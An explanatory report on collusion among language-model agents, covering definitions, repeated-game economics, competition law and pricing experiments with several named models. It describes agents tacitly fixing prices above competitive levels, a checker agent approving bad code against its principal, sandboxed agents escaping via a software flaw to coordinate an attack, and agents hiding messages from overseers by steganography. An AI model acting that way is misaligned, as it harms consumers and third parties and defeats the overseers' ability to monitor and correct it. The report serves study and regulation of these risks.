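# Collusion among language-model agents: what it is, how it arises and what the law covers

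## What collusion between AI agents means

Collusion is joint conduct by two or more parties that breaks a rule or harms someone outside the group, and that works only because each party takes part. In a cartel, the textbook case, firms that should compete agree to keep their prices high, and customers pay more. The parties used to be people or companies run by people, but they can now also be programs built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In experiments, and in a July 2026 attack on the software company Hugging Face, such programs acted together against rules or outsiders although nobody had told them to.

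### Agents, principals and rules

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions over many steps to pursue a goal that someone has set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the core of an agent as a loop in which the model plans the next step, the surrounding software carries it out using the agent's tools, and the outcome is fed back to the model for the next plan. A chatbot that answers a question and stops has no such loop. An operator can start many copies of one agent, each with its own task and record of events. The copies can affect one another through any channel they share, such as messages, a file they can edit or a market where they post prices.

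Companies still rarely build teams of agents on purpose. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found the main exception in software development, where one coding agent hands parts of a job to several worker agents. But agents can also interact without anyone planning it, for instance when two employees' assistants work on the same document.

An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for, such as a shop that lets an agent set its prices. A designer-set rule is a limit that the agent's designer or operator places on its conduct. The rule may be a sentence in the prompt (the written instructions to the model), such as "do not share cost data with other sellers", or a protocol that fixes which agent can send what to whom. It may also be built into the system, as with a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that the agent is not supposed to be able to leave. An agent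 can break a rule in a prompt by acting against it, but it has to find a flaw in a sandbox to get out. Laws and a marketplace's terms also limit what agents may do, but they bind the principal, who may not have passed them on to the agent.

### Three definitions of collusion

In economics, the competitive price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, which game theorists call the Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profit, and any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive. A high price alone does not show collusion, because a seller may have misjudged demand and will correct the price once it notices. Economists say sellers collude when reward and punishment keep the price high. Each seller keeps its price high because the others then do the same, and it expects a price war if it undercuts them. Ivaldi,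 Jullien and colleagues (2007), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, describe tacit collusion as the ability of a few large sellers to coordinate, even without explicit agreement, to raise prices or profits at consumers' expense.

Lawyers look first for an agreement, meaning a commitment or meeting of minds between firms. An agreement and a supracompetitive price can each occur without the other. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and never undercut each other may hold a supracompetitive price without having agreed to. Two manufacturers may also agree to raise prices and then not do so.

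To cover cases outside markets as well, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define AI collusion as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". This is broader than collusion among people, which they say generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. They expect groups of agents to fail in three ways: agents with the same goal may fail to cooperate (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents may cooperate where they should not (collusion). Even agents that had no reason to compete can collude in this sense. For example, two agents on the same team, with the same goal, collude if they work together on something their designers did not want.

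The word "unwanted" is the weak point in this definition because it doesn't specify who must object. Two sellers may be delighted that their agents keep prices high. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) uses a stricter standard from the economics of cartels, which defines collusion as a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at the expense of others. This standard can't be applied where no such rule or norm exists, even if customers are paying more. A test based only on harm is too broad, since two agents that jointly design a better product also harm the rival who loses sales. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem and list it as an open problem. The definition at the head of this section is broad because it requires only a broken rule or a harmed outsider, and it doesn't determine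 whether a given case deserves a remedy.

### Are secrecy, intent and communication necessary?

Foxabbott and co-authors (2023) split the common notion of collusion into a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a mutual benefit at the expense of others, and kept only the last. They argued that collusion does the same harm whether or not the agents hide it, and that a definition should not require assuming that artificial systems have intentions. Their formal version compares two sets of strategies for the same group of agents. The new set is weakly collusive if every colluder does better and every victim does worse than under the old one. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both sets are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The strong version is close to the economist's definition because it tests whether the high price is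 self-sustaining.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that this definition reintroduces intention, because saying that an agent is better off requires knowing what it values, and it is unclear whether LLMs have consistent preferences. They point to the attack on Hugging Face, which mattered because it harmed the company; the agents were not obviously better off afterwards. They therefore let an outside party, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions count as harmful. Unlike Foxabbott and co-authors, they also require that the agents have communicated, and they treat agents that have not as merely coordinating.

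With that dispute in view, the three definitions can be put to the test.

None of them requires secrecy. Sellers can coordinate by watching each other's published prices, and an open agreement to fix prices is still an agreement. Idowu and colleagues describe how container-shipping companies signalled planned price rises through public announcements until the European Commission stopped the practice. Hammond and co-authors mention secrecy when they describe collusion among people, but their definition of AI collusion does not include it.

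The definitions differ on whether collusion requires intent. Economists look for a pattern of conduct in which a price cut triggers a price war, and they can find it in a program as easily as in a manager. The legal definition requires a meeting of minds, which presupposes parties that have minds. Hammond and co-authors don't require intent, because their test is whether the cooperation goes against the wishes of designers or society.

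Communication is the hardest of the three to settle because authors use the word differently. An economist does not require messages. A lawyer who has to prove an agreement will usually look for them, although European Union and United Kingdom law also covers "concerted practices", meaning knowing coordination that falls short of agreement. Rose and colleagues require communication, but they count observing another agent's past actions as a form of it. Two sellers who react to each other's prices therefore meet their definition, which removes most of the disagreement with Foxabbott and co-authors. Their definition still excludes two agents that act alike with no contact of any kind. Between people, this would be a coincidence that a definition could ignore, but it is a real possibility when the agents are copies of one program.

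### Against the principal, or against outsiders

Agents can collude against outsiders or against their principals, the people or organisations that deployed them. Principals have a reason to stop collusion that defeats their own rules or purposes, but little reason to stop collusion that profits them and harms others, such as their customers. Reid and colleagues observe that collusion between pricing agents, unlike most agent failures, typically benefits the organisation that deployed them, while harming consumers and the integrity of the market. They conclude that controls on such agents have to be mandatory for everyone in a marketplace, because no seller gains by adopting them alone.

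A principal has every reason to stop its own agents from conspiring against it, but may not know that they are doing so. Suppose a company has one agent write code and another check it. If the checker approves work that it should have rejected, the company loses the protection it thought it had, while its records show that the code passed review. Hammond and colleagues point out that several leading proposals for keeping advanced AI safe similarly have one system supervise or attack another, and rely on the two not cooperating. Agents can also conspire without being told to, and *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate, has a category for this called "unprompted collusion".

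In some cases, agents both evade their operator's controls and act against a third party. In the Hugging Face attack, as Rose and colleagues describe it, agents confined to sandboxes used a software flaw to build communication channels their operator had not intended, then used those channels to coordinate attacks on a third party.

### Explicit and tacit collusion among people

People collude explicitly when they exchange messages about what each will do. Several truck makers ran such a cartel for years, coordinating their prices and delaying when buyers would bear the higher costs of cutting emissions. In 2016, the European Commission fined members of the cartel a total of 2.93 billion euros. One member, MAN, escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues, who report the case, explain that such leniency makes each member worry that another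 will confess first and go free.

People collude tacitly when they observe and respond to each other's actions without exchanging messages. This leaves no meeting that a participant could reveal, but it makes coordination harder. Sellers have to settle on a common price without discussing it, and each may favour a different price if their products or costs differ. When a rival's sales rise, they have to work out whether it secretly cut its price or just had a good month. They also have to punish cheating by cutting their own prices, which costs them money, and hope that the rival sees the cut as a penalty and not as the start of a price war.

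These difficulties explain why collusion is easier, according to the cartel research that Idowu and colleagues draw on, when few sellers meet repeatedly, can see what the others do, have much to gain, and face little threat from newcomers. The format of an auction can matter for the same reasons. When bidders call out rising bids, they can signal to each other and respond at once if someone breaks the agreement. In a sealed-bid auction, a colluding bidder can secretly undercut the agreed price and win the contract before the others find out.

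### When collusion pays

A simple model from the theory of repeated games illustrates these conditions with numbers. Two sellers offer the same product, and customers buy from whoever is cheaper. If both charge the monopoly price, they make a combined profit of 100 per period, or 50 each. A seller who charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost 100 in that period. The other seller then charges the competitive price in every later period, and neither makes any profit.

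Whether undercutting is worth it depends on how much a seller values later profit. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the worth today of one unit of profit in the next period. A seller who keeps to the high price gets 50 now, a sum worth 50d from the next period, 50d² from the one after, and so on:

50 + 50d + 50d² + … = 50/(1 − d)

A seller who undercuts gets 100 and then nothing. Keeping the price high is at least as good if 50/(1 − d) ≥ 100, that is, if d ≥ 0.5.

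With four sellers, each gets only 25 per period from the high price, while the gain from undercutting is still 100. The condition becomes 25/(1 − d) ≥ 100, so d must be at least 0.75. For n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which gives 0.9 for ten. Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers because each earns less from the high price but can still gain the same amount by undercutting.

Slower detection also raises the threshold. If the other seller needs an extra period to notice, the undercutter collects 100 twice, worth 100 + 100d, and the threshold with two sellers goes from 0.5 to about 0.71.

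The condition states when sellers can sustain a high price, but not how they reach it, since the competitive price is also an equilibrium at every value of d. Sellers are usually patient enough to meet the condition. A seller who discounts the future by five per cent a year and changes prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999 per day, far above the threshold even for a hundred sellers. If people still find tacit collusion hard, the difficulty has to be in finding the high price and policing it. Software that reads every rival's price each minute and responds every time might be better at both.

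It is also unclear what d stands for when the agent is an LLM, because the agent doesn't keep the profit and won't be around next year to benefit from it. It may be prompted to maximise long-run profit, or its prompt may not mention the future at all. We can therefore use the model to work out when collusion would serve the principals, but we need experiments to find out whether their agents will collude.

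### What changes with LLM agents

Rival companies often rent their models from the same few suppliers, so their agents may be nearly identical. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, and they relate this to an old argument in decision theory. An agent facing a near-copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, and so cooperate even in a game played only once.

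The two sellers above show how much this could matter. In a single round, a seller who takes the other's choice as fixed always does better by undercutting. Now suppose that the other seller makes the same choice with probability p. A high price earns 50 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Undercutting earns 100 with probability 1 − p and about zero otherwise, since two undercutters compete away each other's profit. Even without repetition or punishment, the high price is therefore at least as profitable on average if 50p ≥ 100(1 − p), that is, if p is at least two thirds.

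Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one's own choice does not cause the copy's. Even so, two copies of one program with the same prompt and market data will tend to post similar prices, whatever reasoning either produces. Differences in prompts and data, and randomness in how LLMs generate text, make their behavior less alike, so how similar two agents are in practice has to be measured. If they do keep prices high in this way, their conduct fits the wide definition of collusion, because the profit depends on both of them. It is neither explicit nor tacit collusion, however, because neither agent has responded to the other, and the coordination took place earlier, when both principals picked the same model.

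Agents can also communicate in ways that a human reader would miss. Steganography is the practice of hiding one message inside another, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gives an example in *AI and collusion* (2026): agents instructed not to share sensitive information hid it in a remark about the weather. In tests from 2024 that Hammond and colleagues report, GPT-4 got a hidden message past an overseer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, and the increase from one to the other is more informative than either figure. Reid and colleagues add that agents can signal through their choice of topic or through the size or timing of a bid. A bid whose last digits carry a code is both an action and a message. If an agent uses the code to tell another what to do next, the collusion is explicit, though an observer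 who sees only bids will take it for tacit.

Colluding agents may sometimes leave no message to decode. Rose and colleagues examined one test environment in which collusion arose without instructions, and the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes.

The human concept of intent also fits AI agents badly. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans" or "colludes", they mean that its outputs are ones we would associate with planning or colluding in a person, and they make no claim about its internal workings. An agent's written plan to keep prices high is evidence about how it came to its price, but weaker evidence than a manager's memo, because the text a model produces before it acts may not reflect what drives the action. Idowu and colleagues think it nearly impossible to prove whether an agent set out to coordinate or arrived at a profitable state by chance.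 That may be too pessimistic for cases where agents discuss the scheme openly. In other cases, an investigator has to look for intent in the people involved, by examining what the principal asked for, what the developer trained the model to do, and what either of them knew.

### Ezrachi and Stucke's four scenarios

The best-known classification of algorithmic collusion by the role people play in it predates LLM agents. The CMA takes its four scenarios from *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, by the competition-law scholars Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), and from an earlier book of theirs.

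1. Classic collusion with new tools. Rivals agree to fix prices and use software to carry out and police the deal. In a 2016 case two sellers of posters agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and had pricing software put the agreement into effect. The CMA calls such conduct unambiguously illegal.
2. Hub and spoke. Rivals coordinate through a common third party, such as a supplier of pricing software. Each sends it confidential data, and it recommends or sets prices on the basis of the pooled information. The rivals need never speak to each other. UK law accepts that an indirect exchange of this kind can be illegal.
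3. The predictable agent. Each firm separately adopts software that reacts to the market in a foreseeable way, for example by following a price leader and punishing anyone who cuts. No one makes an agreement, but prices may settle where an agreement would have put them. The UK prohibition applies only so far as the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice, although the CMA can also investigate the market as a whole and order remedies without proving either.
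4. Autonomous systems. Firms tell an advanced AI system to maximise profit, and the system learns by itself to coordinate with its rivals. No person intended the result. The CMA describes this scenario without setting out a legal position on it.

The list runs from the poster sellers to the autonomous systems. Human intention plays a smaller part in each successive case, which makes the law harder to apply. An LLM agent could appear anywhere on the list, since a seller can order it to fix prices as easily as leave it to work out its own pricing strategy.

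Rivals that rent the same model fall between two of the scheme's categories. The arrangement resembles a hub, but the scheme's hub pools the rivals' confidential data, and a supplier that sells everybody the same model need not do so. Ezrachi and Stucke (2024) have since extended the hub scenario, arguing that even where rivals use several competing hubs, the hubs may come to coordinate tacitly, which would also weaken competition among the sellers. All of these scenarios concern prices and customers. The scheme does not cover agents that collude against their own principal, such as the checker that approves bad code.

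### Four questions for every case

Because the definitions, the directions and the scenarios cut across each other, a single label such as "algorithmic collusion" settles little. Four questions bring out the facts that matter:

1. Which rule or interest did the agents harm?
2. How did they coordinate: by messages, by answering each other's actions, or through a common origin?
3. Who, if anyone, intended the result?
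4. Which law applies?

The two poster sellers intentionally coordinated through an explicit agreement. This harmed customers and broke the UK's ban on anti-competitive agreements.

Reid and colleagues imagine a harder case. Several large retailers sell on one marketplace, each with an agent instructed to maximise its own profit margin. The marketplace forbids price collusion. Over many rounds, each agent finds that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, and prices settle well above the competitive level. Customers pay more and the marketplace's terms are broken, so the harm is clear. The agents coordinate by watching prices, and no retailer asked for the result or, perhaps, knew of it. The marketplace can suspend a seller under its own terms, but a competition authority would have to find an agreement or a concerted practice in those price movements before it could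 impose a fine.

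## Sellers that raise prices without communicating

Economists first used simpler software to test whether real agents would behave like those of the imaginary retailers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had programs compete repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error with no prior knowledge. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation, defined here as the pair of prices from the last round. After each round, it moves the score of the price it chose towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the best score in the new situation. It picks many prices at random at first and fewer over time. The programs ended up charging prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other did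 the same, and then both raised their prices back up.

Many economists doubted that this would happen outside a simulation. The programs needed a very long training period, during which they priced badly and a competitor could exploit them. In a later experiment that copied the method, training counted as finished only when the programs' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. A shop that changes its prices daily would need more than 270 years to complete that many rounds. Some economists also suspected that the programs had stopped experimenting too early, and so had never found out that undercutting was profitable.

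An LLM doesn't need this training, because it arrives with whatever its developer's training data taught it about business.

### The market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put LLM agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had built. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In each of 300 periods both set a price at the same time, and the number of units that firm 1 sells is

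q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Each exponential measures how attractive one product is to customers. The 2 is the product's quality, and the product's price is subtracted from it. The 0.25 reflects how different the two products are. If it were smaller, more customers would switch products over a small gap in price. The 1 at the end represents the option of buying neither, which more customers take as both prices rise.

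The competitive price in this market is 1.47, at which each firm sells about 47 units and earns 22.3. At the monopoly price of 1.92, each sells only 37 units but earns 33.75. Each firm is tempted to undercut, because if its rival charges 1.92, it earns the most by charging about 1.66, which brings in 41 and leaves the rival with 20. But if the rival would then charge the competitive price forever, repeated-game theory implies that undercutting is unprofitable over time for any firm with a discount factor above roughly 0.39. Patient sellers could therefore sustain the monopoly price if they reached it.

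### The agents and their prompts

Each firm's agent ran on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then one of the strongest models on sale. Fish and colleagues chose it because it was the only one of the five models they tested that found the most profitable price when acting as a monopolist. They ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024.

An LLM keeps no memory between calls, so each period's prompt had to contain all the information the agent would have. The prompt gave the cost of a unit and a price above which no customer would buy. It also listed both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for up to 100 past periods, and included two short files, one for plans and one for insights, which the agent had written in the previous period. The agent then wrote down its thoughts, updated the files and set a price. In a test with a single seller, the agent found the monopoly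 price in all 12 runs when it kept the files, and in 6 of 12 when the researchers wiped both after every period.

The agents never saw the demand formula. Nobody told them that the competitor was a program, and they had no contact except through prices.

The prompt made the user's long-run profit the top priority, and the researchers tried two endings for it. In the first, they asked the agent to explore many strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they also asked it to explore, including risky or aggressive options, and reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". An ordinary shopkeeper could have written either ending, and neither mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

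### What they charged

The researchers ran each version 21 times and looked at the last 50 periods. Prices were above the competitive level in both versions. With the reminder about lower prices, they averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Without it, they were clearly higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and the two firms' combined profit came close to a monopolist's.

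The reminder moved the price by changing what the agents focused on, without giving them new information. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, the agents said yes 20 times out of 20 under either prompt.

Other changes of wording had effects that were hard to predict. In a third version, the researchers told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Economic theory suggests that impatience weakens collusion, but the average price hardly moved (1.685 compared with 1.689), and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the agents to reason about it more. In a separate auction experiment, bidders told that lower bids mean lower payments kept 11.5 per cent of the item's value as profit, while those told that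 higher bids win more often kept 0.6 per cent. A seller therefore cannot easily tell whether a harmless-looking phrase will raise its prices.

GPT-4 is long out of date, so the team repeated the first version of the pricing experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, at a high reasoning setting. Prices averaged 1.79 (median 1.72), and profits were about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The gain was smaller than GPT-4's under the same prompt, but prices were still above the competitive level after more than two years of progress in the models.

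### Does fear of a price war keep prices high?

The economist's definition of collusion requires that reward and punishment hold prices up. Fish and colleagues first read the agents' plans to find out whether this was happening. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. Such sentences were more common under the prompt that led to higher prices.

The researchers then tested whether such sentences affected prices. They went back to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and had it choose a price again. They did this 3,024 times, using three different sentences. The new prices averaged 0.039 higher than the original ones, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. The price-war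 sentences raised prices more for agents with the reminder about lower prices (0.058) than for those without it (0.020), which suggests that agents without the reminder were already pricing as though they planned to avoid price wars.

This is good evidence that the written plans influence prices. Few studies of LLMs establish that the text their subjects produce affects their behaviour. The erased insights could explain part of each effect, but not why the effects went in opposite directions. A shift of 5 per cent of the markup is far smaller than the gap between the competitive price and the prices the agents reached, so concern about price wars can only be part of the explanation.

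The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. The researchers estimated how each agent's price responded to the other's price in the previous period. Under the first prompt, a cut of 10 cents by one agent was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other. Under the second prompt, the response was about a fifth of a cent. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, so the response under the first prompt would grow to about 2 cents if the rival kept its price down. This is consistent with reward and punishment, as Fish and colleagues say, but the punishment is too mild to deter a price cut. By the demand formula, a firm that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and met only this response would keep earning about 39 per period, compared with 34 before the cut.

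The estimate averages over many small everyday price changes, and the agents might have reacted more strongly to a large cut. But they may also have been avoiding price wars that would never have happened. In that case, prices stayed high because neither agent tested the other, which resembles the old suspicion about Q-learning, and a single seller that experiments a little more might be enough to break up the arrangement. Customers pay the same under either explanation.

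### Telling agents not to collude

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that agents built on DeepSeek-R1 tended towards tacit collusion in the same kind of pricing market, even when the prompt told them not to collude. DeepSeek-R1 is a freely downloadable model from 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The agents needed no files for plans and insights, because this reasoning served the same purpose. The researchers could also push the agents towards very collusive or very competitive prices, and another LLM could not tell which from the text of their reasoning. The paper concludes that such agents should have to pass a test of their behaviour before they make market decisions.

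Other experiments give conflicting results on whether a ban works. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) told agents running on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The price charged by two agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above the product's cost and far below the competitive price. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested a ban in a market where firms choose quantities, using agents from three companies, some of them also running on GPT-5-mini. According to Lee's summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the agents did.

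The choice of model can't fully explain these differences, since GPT-5-mini appears on both sides. The wording of the ban and the type of market also differed, and experiments by Fish and colleagues show that wording alone can have a large effect. For now, finding out whether a ban works requires testing it with the particular model, prompt and market.

A ban that pushes the price down to 1.04 also cuts each firm's profit to about 2 per period, compared with 22 at the competitive price. No seller would choose such a ban, and a regulator that wanted to impose one would have to check the prompts.

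### Dividing a market

Sellers can also collude by dividing products between them. Lin and co-authors (2024) placed agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models from 2024 and earlier, in a Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything sells. Two firms could each make the same two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than the other firm could. The agents could not communicate. Over time, according to Lee's summary, each withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply.

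Some specialisation would happen under competition as well, because the cheaper producer normally sells more. The harm comes when the other producer withdraws, as an invented example shows. Suppose two firms sell the same two products, and each firm is the cheaper producer of one. The price of each product is 100 minus the total quantity, and a unit costs the cheaper producer 40 and the other firm 50. If the firms compete, the cheaper producer makes about 23 units, the other makes about 13, and the price is about 63. If the other withdraws, the cheaper producer makes 30 units and charges 70. When each firm gives up the product it makes at higher cost, it gains a monopoly on the other product, and its total profit rises from about 722 to 900.

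This outcome is harder to detect than a high price in a shared market. An investigator looking at either product would see a single efficient producer, and would have to ask why the second firm had left a market where it could still have made money.

### Unequal sellers

In most of these experiments, both sellers used the same model and had the same prompt and information. Real competitors differ, and Keppo and colleagues tested which differences matter. They used the same market as Fish and colleagues and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). They ran each pairing ten times.

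Two agents told to use a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22 per cent above the competitive level. Two agents told to use a discount factor of 0, which means considering only the current period, charged the competitive price. When a patient agent (0.95) was paired with an impatient one (0), the price was 10 per cent above the competitive level. The impatient agent kept its price slightly below the other's, and the patient agent charged less than it would have with another patient agent. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that a preference for sooner profit changed nothing, because the agents in that test had read only that sooner is better. An agent with a mild preference for sooner profit still has reason to collude.

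The price fell further, to 7 per cent above the competitive level, when only one of the two agents could see its rival's past prices. Keppo and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which a seller notices a price cut only with some probability. Under the demand formula above, a seller needs a discount factor of at least 0.39 to resist undercutting if its rival always notices. The threshold rises to 0.56 if the rival notices half the time, and to 0.86 if it notices one time in ten. In a typical run, the agent without the data kept its price at 1.60 regardless of what its rival charged. The other agent tried a higher price, got no response, and then undercut it at 1.55 for the rest of the run.

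The researchers also paired an LLM with a trained Q-learning program. Prices never settled, and ended 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. Using a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 as the partner, however, made almost no difference to the price, which was 21 per cent above the competitive level, but the agents took more than twice as long to reach it.

Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion fades as the number of sellers grows, with prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level for three, four and five sellers. They measure all three against the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as sellers join. The demand formula gives the right comparison:

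| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 (never settled) |

Groups of three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Groups of four charged about 23 per cent above their competitive price, and groups of five about 15 per cent. The figure for five is the lowest price that any of them charged in the final round, so the others charged at least that much. Collusion gets harder with more sellers, as theory predicts, but it weakens more slowly than the published percentages suggest.

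The word "fragility" in the paper's title also fits the newer model less well. The researchers repeated some of their tests with GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two equal and patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At 2.31, so many customers stay away that each firm earns only about 24. When the agents differed in patience, the price fell to 2.00, which is still above the monopoly price but much closer to it, and each firm earns about 33 at that price. The difference in patience therefore lowered the price for customers and also brought the firms closer to the largest profit they could make together.

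### Models from different companies

Competing shops may give their agents the same goal and data but rent the models from different companies. Lee tested this in September 2026 with four sellers in a larger version of the same market. The models were the cheapest from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. All ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of the time. Lee tested every market in which all four sellers used the same model, every market in which two sellers used one model and two used another, and the market in which each seller used a different model. Each market ran 20 times for 200 periods.

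Lee calculated the share of the monopoly rent that each group of sellers captured. Monopoly rent is the extra profit that a monopoly would bring over competition. Four Claude sellers captured 79 per cent on average, four Gemini sellers 72 per cent and four DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent.

Four GPT sellers captured none of the extra profit available from collusion, even though their average price was 2.62, above the monopoly price of 2.05. The agents kept moving their prices towards each other's latest prices and never settled. Profits were low because customers had stopped buying, so the market would have looked competitive to anyone who checked only profits.

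The first round of each run bears on the idea that copies of one model may coordinate without any contact. The agents had not yet seen anyone's prices, and each of Lee's runs left some randomness in the models' answers. Even so, all 220 Gemini sellers in the experiment opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50. In most markets the agents then lowered their prices. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets the price stayed at 3.00 to the end, which was bad for customers and left the sellers with less than half of the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

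Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Sellers captured 31 per cent of the rent on average in mixed markets and 40 per cent in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result depended on which models were mixed. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92 per cent, more than either model did in a single-model market, and adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised the figure from 24 to 73 per cent. Claude and DeepSeek together captured 33 per cent, and the market with one seller of each of the four models only 2 per cent. When Lee corrected for making seven comparisons, none passed the main statistical test, and only the one for the four-model market passed a second test. The overall pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the figure for any one pair.

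### Leaders and followers

Lee attributes the pattern to price leadership, which economists know from markets run by people. One firm posts a high price and the others use it as a guide. If they charge slightly less, they sell more than the leader and still benefit from its high price. The leader earns less than its followers but more than it would under competition, so it may tolerate the arrangement.

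The Gemini agents led in this sense because they started highest and stopped coming down while their price was still high. In the markets they shared with DeepSeek, they charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. That six-cent difference let the DeepSeek sellers capture 87 per cent of the rent that full collusion would have brought them, while the Gemini sellers captured 59 per cent. Across all the pairs, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The firm whose agent pushes prices up is thus not the one that profits most, which could mislead an investigator who tries to identify either firm by looking for the other.

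A leader could stop this by punishing sellers that undercut it, but leaders in Lee's markets rarely did. After the first 30 periods, a Gemini agent that was undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude agent did so 18 per cent of the time. Fish and colleagues also measured weak responses in GPT-4. In both experiments, prices stayed high mostly because the agents didn't change them.

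### Do differences protect customers?

Keppo and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should welcome a variety of algorithms because it makes coordination harder. Lee's results suggest that a variety of model suppliers does not guarantee this. The two disagree partly because they varied different things. Keppo and colleagues gave the sellers different goals and different information, which directly change what a seller gains from undercutting or whether it can tell that a rival has undercut it. Lee changed only the model. When Keppo and colleagues ran their closest equivalent, pairing a larger and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, prices also stayed high, with one agent leading and the other following.

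The two studies differ on who gains from leading. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model set the pattern early and then undercut its follower, at 1.75 against 1.80. In Lee's study, leaders ended up with higher prices than their followers. The disadvantage of leading may vary, and a more capable model might learn to lead first and profit later, but one run is weak evidence for that.

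It is still disputed whether using different algorithms protects against collusion. The strongest evidence that it does comes from pairing an LLM with a Q-learning program, but this pairing is unlikely in real markets because Q-learning is impractical for a real shop. When the sellers were LLMs from different companies, Lee's pairs gave mixed results, and the pairs in *Institutional AI* colluded about as much as sellers that shared a model. Only Lee's market with four different models was close to competitive on average. A regulator that wanted to keep prices down would do better to limit how much of each other's data sellers can see than to count how many companies supply their models.

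### From simulated to real markets

All of this happened in simulated markets, and most of it in one market with one demand formula. Costs never changed, no new competitor arrived, and every customer saw every price. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out much of the complexity of real markets. The ICML position paper argues that simple settings probably make collusion look harder than it is, because real markets have additional features that help sellers collude, such as regular seasons and the same few competitors year after year. Both points are reasonable, but they suggest opposite conclusions about real markets, and a simulation can't determine which matters more.

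Assad and co-authors (2024) studied German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software before LLMs were used to set prices. Lee reports that, where two stations competed, they found that margins (the difference between price and cost) rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. This is evidence that algorithms raise prices in real markets as well as in simulations. It doesn't show how they do it, because the study observed margins and not how the software chose prices. Keppo and colleagues take the result as a sign that sellers have to be alike for prices to rise, but two stations that both use pricing software may use different kinds.

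Studies of older software suggest other ways prices can rise. Musolff (2022) found patterns on Amazon's marketplace that are consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that a difference in how fast sellers can change their prices can itself lead all of them to charge more.

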